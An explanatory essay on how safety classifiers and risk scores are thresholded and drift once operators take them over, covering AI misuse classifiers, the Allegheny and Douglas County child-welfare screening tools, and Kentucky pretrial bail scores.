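# How safety classifiers change when they move from research teams into policy operations

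## What a safety classifier does and what is handed over with it

A safety classifier is an automated system that estimates whether a case is harmful, so that an organisation can act on the cases likely to be harmful without having a person examine every one. The case may be a chat message, a user's account, a hospital patient's record or a phone call about a child at risk. AI companies run misuse classifiers, which estimate whether a request to an AI model, the model's reply or a whole account shows forbidden or dangerous use. Courts, hospitals, police departments and child-welfare agencies have their own scoring tools. Many of these are older, so scholars have had longer to observe what happened to them.

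Researchers usually build and test a safety classifier, then pass it to the people who will run it. At an AI company, those people work in policy operations, which consists of the trust-and-safety, policy, legal and enforcement staff who write the rules, review flags and decide what action to take. They receive the software along with a cut-off, a written definition of harm and some assumptions about the traffic. They can change all of these, and they have reasons to do so that the researchers didn't have, because they are responsible for the complaints, the workload and the incidents.

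### From a score to an action

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse classifier that the AI company Reflection released for reviewing logged conversations. It takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's answer, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in Reflection's policy. The scores have no effect until people choose an action and a threshold, the score at which the tool triggers that action. By default, the tool flags an item when any score reaches 0.5. A flag might put the conversation in a reviewer's queue, block the answer, suspend the account or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the request.

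A false positive is a harmless case that the tool flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of *harmless* cases that the tool flags. When harm is rare, a tool can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

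### One day's traffic at two cut-offs

A hypothetical AI service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its staff can run the classifier at a low cut-off, A, or a higher one, B. The figures are invented, though the false-positive rates for A and B are based on refusal rates that the AI company Anthropic has published for its own classifiers.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
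| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 20 |
| False flags | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.25%, or 1 in 401 | 1.6%, or about 1 in 64 |

At both cut-offs nearly every flag is wrong, even though the classifier leaves more than 99.6% of harmless traffic unflagged. There is so much harmless traffic that the tiny share flagged by mistake far outnumbers the 100 real cases. If a reviewer can check 200 flags a day, A needs about 190 reviewers and B needs 25. Each reviewer would see a real case about every second day at A and three a day at B.

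Suppose the researchers test the same classifier on a typical test set, in which half the cases are harmful. Precision at A is now 99.6%. A common summary figure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On this test F1 is 97% at A and 89% at B, so A looks clearly better. On the live traffic it is 0.5% at A and 3.1% at B, so B looks better. The classifier and its cut-offs are the same in both calculations, and only the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is different.

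Research teams have good reason to report measures that don't depend on a particular cut-off, because they do not know where other people will set it. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as safety classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They ranked the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all cut-offs in one number, and put F1 and false-positive rates in an appendix. Two of their three test sets contain balanced proportions of safe and harmful examples. This approach compares models fairly, but it gives little guidance to someone choosing a cut-off for a specific stream of traffic.

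Classifiers that score the same on a summary measure such as F1 can perform very differently at the threshold an operator has to use. Ovalle and colleagues found that their classifier and a much larger general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had nearly equal F1 on user requests (88.8% and 88.5%). But when each model's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe items, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They attribute the gap to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 and 1, so that a threshold high enough to spare harmless items also misses many harmful ones. Even a 5% limit is generous, since it would allow 500,000 false flags a day on the invented service. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter that screens prompts, reports that the best F1 on its 970 test prompts came at a threshold of 0.60, but cautions that such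 a threshold may not give the fewest harmful answers at a refusal rate users will accept.

### What the cut-off ought to be

None of these measures contains the cost of an error, and without costs there is no way to choose between A and B. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the standard treatment. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting it pass has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

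$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false flag, the cut-off is 0.1%, and the right policy is to act even on cases that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank that may sensibly refuse a large credit-card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The size of the payment matters because missing a larger fraud loses more money. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when the harm from errors differs from record to record, each record can have its own threshold. A misuse classifier that covers both petty fraud and chemical weapons therefore has no single correct cut-off.

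If a miss counts as 999 times as bad as a false flag, cut-off B is better than cut-off A. Counting each false flag as 1, A's weighted errors total about 43,000, with about 38,000 from false flags and 4,995 from its five misses. B's total roughly 25,000, with about 5,000 from false flags and 19,980 from misses. Moving from B to A catches 15 more harmful exchanges but adds 33,000 false flags, or 2,200 for each extra catch. Anyone who prefers A must therefore believe that a miss is more than 2,200 times as bad as a false flag. That may well be right where the harm is mass death, but no test set can settle it.

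Doctors reached the same formula two decades earlier. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate the answer in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) as a threshold of $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing $B$ with $C_{FN}$ and $H$ with $C_{FP}$ gives Elkan's rule. Pauker and Kassirer also worked out a pair of thresholds for cases where a further test is available, which corresponds to human review of a flag. The doctor leaves the patient alone below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders the test in between.

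### When the chooser pays a different price

The rule gives the best cut-off for whoever bears the costs in it. The person who sets the threshold may bear only part of them. Say that this person feels a fraction $a$ of the cost of each false flag and a fraction $b$ of the cost of each miss. The cut-off that suits them is

$$\frac{a\,C_{FP}}{a\,C_{FP}+b\,C_{FN}}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel, and the chooser picks what society would pick, even if the chooser personally feels little of the total. Problems arise when the chooser feels one kind of error more reliably than the other.

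Suppose society still counts a miss as 999 times as bad as a false flag. A manager who hears about every false flag, through complaints and overtime, but about only one miss in ten will want a cut-off of about 1%. If a missed case then reaches the newspapers, the manager feels every miss in full but only a tenth of the harm from false flags, because most wrongly refused users go elsewhere without complaining. The preferred cut-off drops to 0.01%, a hundredfold change, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad the harm is. The manager also now picks A over B, because a miss feels 9,990 times as bad as a false flag, well above the break-even ratio of 2,200. By society's ratio, that switch is a net loss of about 18,000 units a day. Cut-offs should therefore move when responsibility moves, in a direction that depends on which errors the new owner hears about.

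*Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?* (DeKay and Asch, 1998) models a case of this kind, in which a rational doctor fears malpractice suits. Adding the doctor's own liability to the calculation widens the range of disease probabilities at which the doctor prefers to order a test. At some of those probabilities, the test is against the patient's interest and transfers utility from the patient to the doctor and the doctor's insurer. Some patients end up healthier because of a defensive test, but every patient whose treatment plan changes for this reason has a worse expected outcome, judged before the test. This result comes from a model rather than from observing doctors, but it depends on nothing more unusual than a decision-maker with something to lose.

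Political scientists use the term blame avoidance for choosing rules or decisions to limit one's own exposure to criticism rather than to reduce total harm. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. His list of strategies includes scapegoating and passing the buck. He also argued that politicians will give up discretion even when it offers chances to claim credit. An automatic rule is one way to do this, so a score is attractive to an official for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), extended the analysis from politicians to public organisations at every level. He found blame avoidance in how organisations present themselves to the public, divide responsibility and set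 standard operating routines. Scoring tools directly affect the last two. A vendor or research team may be responsible for the model while another office is responsible for the cut-off, and a procedure may require staff to follow the score.

### Four things that can change

After the handover, an organisation can change the classifier's cut-off, its scope, the population it scores, or the consequence of a flag. These changes work differently, although people often describe any of them as making a classifier "stricter" or "looser". Only a change in the cut-off is sure to appear as a new number in the settings.

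Threshold drift is a change over time in how much evidence it takes to trigger an action. It can happen even if nobody changes the numerical cut-off. For example, some misuse classifiers are probes, small models that read the internal activity of a larger language model. When the company updates the larger model, the same probe score may no longer represent the same strength of evidence. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) sets up a test for this that holds the threshold fixed, updates the larger model and compares the probe's false-positive rate before and after. The test counts the probe as damaged if the rate at least doubles, so that it blocks too much, or falls to half or less, so that it lets too much through.

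Scope is the written definition of what the tool is meant to catch. Tasawong and colleagues found that this can be hard to settle when they asked people from the region to label culturally delicate material. Some annotators thought criticism of the Thai royal family was safe and others thought it was unsafe. The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", but the classifiers could only answer safe or harmful, so they counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. Another team could reasonably have made the opposite choices. Organisations disagree about many other subjects too. When Ovalle and colleagues took ten public test sets and used two AI models to check the labels against Reflection's policy, both models found a conflict on about 16% of the items. A policy team that redraws a category therefore changes what counts as an error. A flag that was a false positive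 last month may be a correct catch this month, so precision figures from before and after the change measure different things.

A change of population can come from a launch in a new country, a new product, or new behaviour by the same users. It can reduce the classifier's skill. In Tasawong and colleagues' tests, average scores on requests fell by between 5.4 and 6.1 points when the language changed from English to a Southeast Asian one, with Tamil and Burmese the worst. Even if the classifier's skill stays the same, its probabilities need correcting when the base rate of harm changes. Elkan proved how to correct them, assuming that harmful cases still look like harmful cases and harmless ones like harmless ones. Suppose a classifier learned from examples of which half were harmful, and gives an exchange a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. The odds of harm before looking at the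 exchange were even in training but are 1 to 99,999 on the invented service, so the corrected odds are 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off on the old scale should therefore be about 0.99, and 0.5 would be far too low. Ovalle and colleagues tell users to treat their default of 0.5 as a starting point and to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

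The consequence of a flag is perhaps the easiest part to overlook, because it can change while the model, the cut-off and the definition stay the same. Suppose a flag only sends an exchange to a reviewer, a wrong flag does one unit of harm, and a miss does 999. The cut-off should be 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Later the company decides that a flag will suspend the account immediately, and a wrongful suspension does 50 units of harm. The cut-off should now be 50/1,049, or 4.8%. If nobody raises it, the tool will suspend people on evidence that justified only a review.

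A consequence can also be too weak or too late. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that a perfect detector of faked video and voice calls prevents nothing if the victim ignores the warning or receives it after sending the money. They propose measuring both the share of attacks that a defence stops and the share of innocent calls that it leaves undisturbed, because a defence that interrupted every call would score very well on the first measure.

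### The person between the flag and the consequence

In many of these systems, a person is supposed to review the flag before anything serious happens. The tool often comes with a default recommendation, which takes effect unless the reviewer changes it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. How much protection human review provides depends on how often reviewers override the tool and whether they do so in the right cases.

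An old worry about people who review a classifier's flags is automation bias, which means following an automated output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the tool did not raise it. The idea comes from research on people who supervise machines, including aircraft. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and traced much of the effect to attention. Complacency, a related lapse, appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Later experiments have tested for it in people who review automated flags.

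A cut-off like A gives reviewers a reason to dismiss flags rather than trust them, because 400 in every 401 are false. A reviewer who cleared the whole queue without reading it would be right 99.75% of the time. The other half of automation bias, overlooking what the system does not flag, still applies in full. The five harmful exchanges that the classifier scored too low never enter the queue, and nobody is looking for them.

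The classic account of why front-line staff depart from instructions is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. Their caseloads are too large for the individual attention their training calls for, so they develop shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these shortcuts, added together, effectively become the policy, whatever the official text says. He also thought that managers care about results, and about procedure mainly where it exposes them to scrutiny, while workers need to get through the day's cases safely and keep their discretion.

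In one of his examples, the rules barred American veterans' hospitals from treating outpatients, except those who needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Few patients on the pre-admission list were admitted. Doctors seem to have been entering outpatients as future inpatients so they could treat them. When the rules changed to allow outpatient care openly, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months, and its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from that list to the programme. On paper, the doctors had been following the rule. A reviewer who disagrees with a tool's score can similarly change what goes into the record, and that disagreement will not appear in an organisation's count of how often staff override the tool.

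## Child-welfare risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. Since August 2016, its child-welfare staff have used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them choose which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. An error either puts a family through an investigation it did not need (a false positive) or leaves a child in danger at home (a false negative). The county has given outside researchers enough data to compare the scores with the staff's decisions.

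A team from outside the county government built the tool. According to an older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department invited proposals in 2014 for predicting risk from its Data Warehouse, a store of records on people who use its services. The contract went to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Before the tool was introduced, staff looked up a family's records by hand and had no standard way of weighing them. They screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that staff also had little chance to improve, because they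 never learned what happened to the families afterwards.

### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, most of which concern neglect, where the county can choose whether to investigate. A call screener takes the report, checks the family's records, makes a recommendation and runs the tool. A supervisor then reviews the file, including the score, and decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator, who never sees the score.

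The score runs from 1 to 20. Version 1 of the tool used two statistical models. One estimated the probability that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The developers ranked past cases by these probabilities and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands, so a child who scores 20 resembles the riskiest 5% of children in those cases. The score shows a child's risk relative to other children, and even among those with the top score, fewer than half later enter foster care.

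A report often covers several children, but the screener sees one score, the highest for any child in the family. High scores are therefore much more common among reports than among individual children, 15% of whom score 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a $1 - 0.85^3$, or 39%, chance of including at least one child in that range. The real figure is lower because siblings share parents and much of their history, but the effect is still large. In the county's data for Version 2, 24% of reports had a top score of 18 or more and also met an age condition.

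### The protocols and how they moved

From the start, the county attached a default recommendation to the highest scores. Version 1 labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, though the supervisor could still decline to investigate if they documented the reasons. Version 2, introduced in late 2018, renamed this the high-risk protocol and added a low-risk protocol that recommended no investigation. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) set out the first rules. Some of these rules had changed by April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a review of research on the tool.

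| | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2019 rules) | Rules in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default is to investigate | Foster-care score of 18 or more | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 |
| Default is not to investigate | No such rule | Score of 10 or less, with every child aged 12 or older | Score of 12 or less, with every child aged 7 or older |

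The upper cut-off has stayed at 18. The lower one rose by two points and the minimum age fell by five years, so the tool now recommends against investigating many families with primary-school children for whom it would previously have left the decision to the screener. Under the 2019 rules, the low-risk label began as a recommendation, and the county later made it the default choice in the software. When the 2019 document was published, only 4% of reports met the low-risk conditions and 72% fell under neither protocol.

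The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes the changes in these policies to its leadership, with input from front-line staff and data analysis. Staff opinion also affected what the model predicts. Version 2 dropped the model that predicted another report, partly because screeners did not think the families it scored highly needed investigating. A bitter custody dispute, for example, can produce many calls about one child. Vaithianathan and colleagues add that reporting is the most racially disproportionate step in the process and that the dropped model did not improve the match with hospital injuries. They also added the current call's allegations to the model, because screeners had always relied on them and a score that ignored them seemed less believable. Version 2 also dropped public-benefits records because their format no longer matched the data used to build the model.

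A family that meets the conditions for a protocol gets a label instead of a number, so the screener can't tell an 18 from a 20, or a 12 from a 1.

Supervisors often override the high-risk default. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that supervisors screened out 21.0% of the children with a mandatory label under Version 1. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) put the figure at 34% for the period to December 2017. The two teams filtered the data differently, and Cheng and colleagues used scores that the county had later corrected. Both figures show that the "mandatory" label was inaccurate, although the county's older web page told the public that allegations at this level "must be investigated".

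Supervisors who override the default of investigating must leave a written explanation under their own name, while those who follow it do not have to explain their decision. If a child later comes to harm, a supervisor who overrode the default has more to answer for. No study has shown that fear of blame drives decisions in Allegheny County, but the rule gives staff a reason unrelated to the family to prefer investigation. The county's own review summarises interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also knew little about how it worked, and some reran it with slightly different data to see what changed the score.

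### When the tool showed the wrong score

For at least the first 17 months, the tool showed screeners some incorrect scores. When a screener ran it, it queried the county's databases, and some queries returned zero where the true value was positive, so the model could miss part of a family's record. The county later recalculated the scores from the correct data, which let researchers compare the score the screener saw for each report with the one the screener should have seen. Most pairs were equal or close.

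De-Arteaga and her co-authors used a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They grouped reports with similar displayed scores by whether the correct score was higher, lower or the same. Staff who simply followed the displayed score would investigate all three groups equally often. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, after excluding reports without a score, reports that the law required staff to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation.

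Staff relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one and around 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been right. Investigators, who never saw either score, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the other families they visited.

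Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff treated overestimated and correctly scored families much the same, except at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that displayed a mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong label than a right one, but they still investigated most families with a wrong label. They would have investigated some of these families anyway, since a family whose true score is 16 or 17 usually has a worrying history. The data do not show which investigations happened because of the label.

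Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned a mandatory label. The figure rose to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and her co-authors attribute the rise to the tool, and it began in the month of the launch. Yet after the launch, staff investigated truly high-risk families about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. If the label were responsible for the whole rise, families who wrongly went without it should have been investigated less often. One possible explanation is that the fault erased records, so the families it affected most had long records, which a screener could still read in the Data Warehouse.

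That access is also the paper's main explanation for why staff caught so many mistakes. The screeners had heard the call and could read the correct records, so they had evidence that the faulty model lacked. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. It may also have helped that the tool gave no reasons for its scores, because staff who saw a list of incorrect inputs might have felt no need to check the originals. These explanations are conjectures, because the researchers could not vary the conditions.

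The fault persisted while screeners overrode individual scores without realising that the tool had a systematic problem. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues date the end of the wrong scores to December 2017, but Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that some inputs remained wrong until February 2019. The high override rate did not reveal the fault, because an override of a wrong score looks the same as an override by someone who dislikes the tool.

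### Experienced and newer screeners

If the screeners caught errors because they had learned the job without a score, people hired after 2016 should be worse at catching them. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners were those who had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it. Junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. The regressions compared reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, ages and family circumstances, and adjusted for the supervisor and the month.

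Senior screeners were far more likely than junior ones to investigate similar reports, and junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that either group was better at correcting for the wrong scores. This counts against the idea that screeners could correct the scores because they had trained without the tool. It does not rule the idea out, because junior screeners could consult the same records and worked beside senior colleagues.

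As senior screeners leave, an office with this pattern of investigation rates will investigate fewer families at any given score and follow the score more closely. Staff turnover would then cause threshold drift without any change to the model or the protocols. The study did not follow the office long enough to show whether this happened.

### Why two findings on race can both hold

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions staff made with the tool's help to a hypothetical policy based on the score alone. Under that policy, the county would have investigated every family with a score of 15 or more, the point at which Version 1's label changed from medium to high risk. The comparison covered reports from August 2016 to May 2018. The researchers also reported investigation rates from before the launch.

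| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone, same period (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The authors concluded that staff had cut the tool's racial gap by more than half. They tried other cut-offs and always found a smaller gap when staff were involved. However, a cut-off of 15 gives the tool alone its second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. The authors also observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. These staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for factors the tool could not consider. They did not describe deliberately trying to reduce the racial gap, which fits the data, since many of their departures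 from the score widened it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports from 2010 to 2020 to study how the gap between Black and white families changed when the tool launched. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points before the launch, and the gap in the share of children removed from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, their comparison group was abuse reports that the county had to investigate by law, with or without a score. Both effects were concentrated among high-risk families, where the default applied.

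The table shows how staff can reduce the tool's disparity, as one team concludes, while the tool can also reduce theirs, as the other concludes. The disparity is largest when decisions follow the tool alone, smaller when staff decide without it, and smallest when staff decide with it.

The tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations even though the gap in its own advice was larger, at 20 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the launch, Black families were 11 points more likely to be investigated than white families, and 6 points more likely than white families *with the same score*. The other 5 points or so came from Black families having higher scores on average. After the launch, the gap between families with the same score fell by 3.1 points, almost exactly as much as the total gap. The tool therefore helped because staff began to treat families with similar scores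 more alike. If staff followed the score completely, the gap between families with the same score would disappear, but every difference in scores would carry over fully into the decisions.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair description of county policy, but the comparison is still useful for predicting what would happen if overworked staff stopped overriding its scores. The results of their before-and-after study may reflect something else that changed for Black and white families around the launch. They found similar trends for the two groups before the launch, which makes this less likely. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped to build the tool.

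In Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues' figures, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children narrowed even though both rates rose, because the rate for white children rose more. De-Arteaga and her co-authors, using different exclusions, found that the overall rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many families as its resources allow.

It is harder to establish whether the decisions became more accurate. In an evaluation commissioned by the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose for the families that staff investigated and may have fallen slightly for those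 they did not. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who judged errors by later removals, report fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and white children. All these measures depend on what the county did next, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child after the opposite decision.

### The audit and the county's answer

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, published the most detailed criticism of the tool in 2023, in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the ACLU took an interest when the US Department of Justice became concerned that the tool was permanently flagging parents with disabilities. The county supplied anonymised records and the model's weights, and the auditors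 retrained the model without some of the data.

One objection is that the tool gives a whole family a single score. In an example the auditors invented, children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, but the eldest child's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. In the county's data, this way of scoring labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. When the auditors scored each child separately, the racial gap was much smaller except at the very top and bottom of the scale. The developers had mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children, although staff never see an individual child's score. When accuracy was measured by household, the tool sometimes had more false positives and larger racial differences.

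The auditors also objected to the model's use of records showing whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or the juvenile probation system, which a family cannot change. Juvenile probation records appeared in 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of other reports. These records added almost nothing to the tool's accuracy. Without them, the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.739 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later enters foster care has a higher score than one who doesn't. A parent's use of public mental-health services could raise a child's score by as much as three points, and removing that information also made little difference to the AUC.

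A change of 0.002 in the AUC, the statistic the developers were trying to maximise, is too small to justify using such sensitive data on grounds of accuracy. Removing the data could still change decisions about some families. The auditors found that leaving out the juvenile probation data would have reduced the share of affected families labelled high risk by more than 10%.

A deeper problem is that the model predicts removal from home, which the county and the courts decide. If officials are quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, the model will rate those families as riskier. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged this concern and checked the scores against hospital records. After a high-risk report, the odds of a child visiting hospital with an injury were 1.73 times those after other reports. This is good evidence that the score captures some real danger, but the link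 was weaker for Black children (odds ratio 1.41) than for other children (1.89). They also tested whether the score predicted cancer, which a measure of abuse should not do. The link with cancer was not statistically significant overall, but it was for children who were not Black (1.68). The score may therefore also reflect general differences in health or hospital use.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. The county had answered other critics at length, including the writer Virginia Eubanks in 2018 and the Associated Press in 2022. The county's Department of Human Services did not list the audit among the references in its 2024 review, but it did respond to similar complaints from parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups. It said their concerns "did not appear justified" and that they had not seen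 the evidence of shrinking racial gaps. It cited an earlier draft of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, which found a 73% smaller racial gap in removals but measured removals only among investigated families.

This reply addresses the charge that the tool made the county's decisions less equal, but not the objections to household scoring, permanent records or disability data. A tool can improve on the decisions staff make without it and still contain features that its owners could remove with little downside.

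### Middling scores in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of staff conversations about scores, which records of decisions cannot capture. The transcripts come from the Department of Human Services in Douglas County, Colorado, which used a different tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. The tool came from the same Auckland research centre as Allegheny's and also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. The county tested it in a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

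Teams of caseworkers in Douglas County discuss each report and agree on what to do. The trial gave only some teams access to the score. These teams were supposed to form an initial view, look at the score, and then make a final decision. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings that covered 207 reports.

Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the rest. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another said scores in the middle were useless. The screen also displayed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, so a team could have picked a probability above which it would investigate, but none did. Management set no cut-off either, so caseworkers had no way to decide from a score of 12 whether to investigate.

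The caseworkers accepted scores that agreed with the team's view and usually explained away those that did not. They said the tool gave too much weight to old records or to alcohol, or that it did not account for the present allegation, a new step-parent or a counsellor already working with the family. Some of these points were correct, since the tool did not use the current report. Others were guesses by people who admitted they had not read the training material.

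Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports where the score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards investigating the case. Across the transcripts, the score was not significantly associated with the decision. The study covers one county in the tool's early months, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so later practice may differ.

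Comparing Douglas County with Allegheny County suggests that a default decision may influence teams more than the score itself. Douglas County showed its teams a score and left the decision to them, and their decisions barely changed. Allegheny County pre-selected an investigation for scores of 18 or more, and its decisions changed most in that range. Nobody assigned the two policies at random, and the counties differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. American courts have tried giving judges similar default recommendations.

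### The tool today

Allegheny County was still using the tool as of October 2026. In 2024 it planned to train new screeners in how the tool works, give staff feedback on their overrides, and perhaps replace the single score with several scores for different outcomes. The current version of *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the county's Department of Human Services, no longer says that high-scoring allegations must be investigated, and it emphasises professional judgment. It also describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, whereas the county's 2024 review described it as the likelihood that a judge would order the child removed from home.

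## Bail and sentencing scores in American courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first post money, known as bail. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

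Many courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest. The public can see only some of judges' mistakes. Newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can ever show that a judge was wrong to jail someone who would have come back to court. McKay notes that this imbalance may push judges towards harshness.

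### How Kentucky turned points into advice

A risk score becomes a recommendation when officials divide the scores into bands and assign an action to each. Kentucky took these steps at different times, so researchers can study them separately.

The state's pretrial agency built its own tool by fitting a regression model to court records. From March 2011 to June 2013, the tool had 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two, and a previous felony conviction added one. Totals ran from 0 to 24, and the agency called 0 to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

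Within 24 hours of the booking, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant in jail, added up the points and telephoned a judge. The officer described the charges and the incident and could mention the risk band, but not the point total. The judge then decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

Starting in June 2011, a state law known as House Bill 463 recommended that judges release defendants in the low-risk and moderate-risk bands without money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. It also required officers and judges to discuss each defendant's band, which had been optional. A judge could still override the recommendation by giving a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

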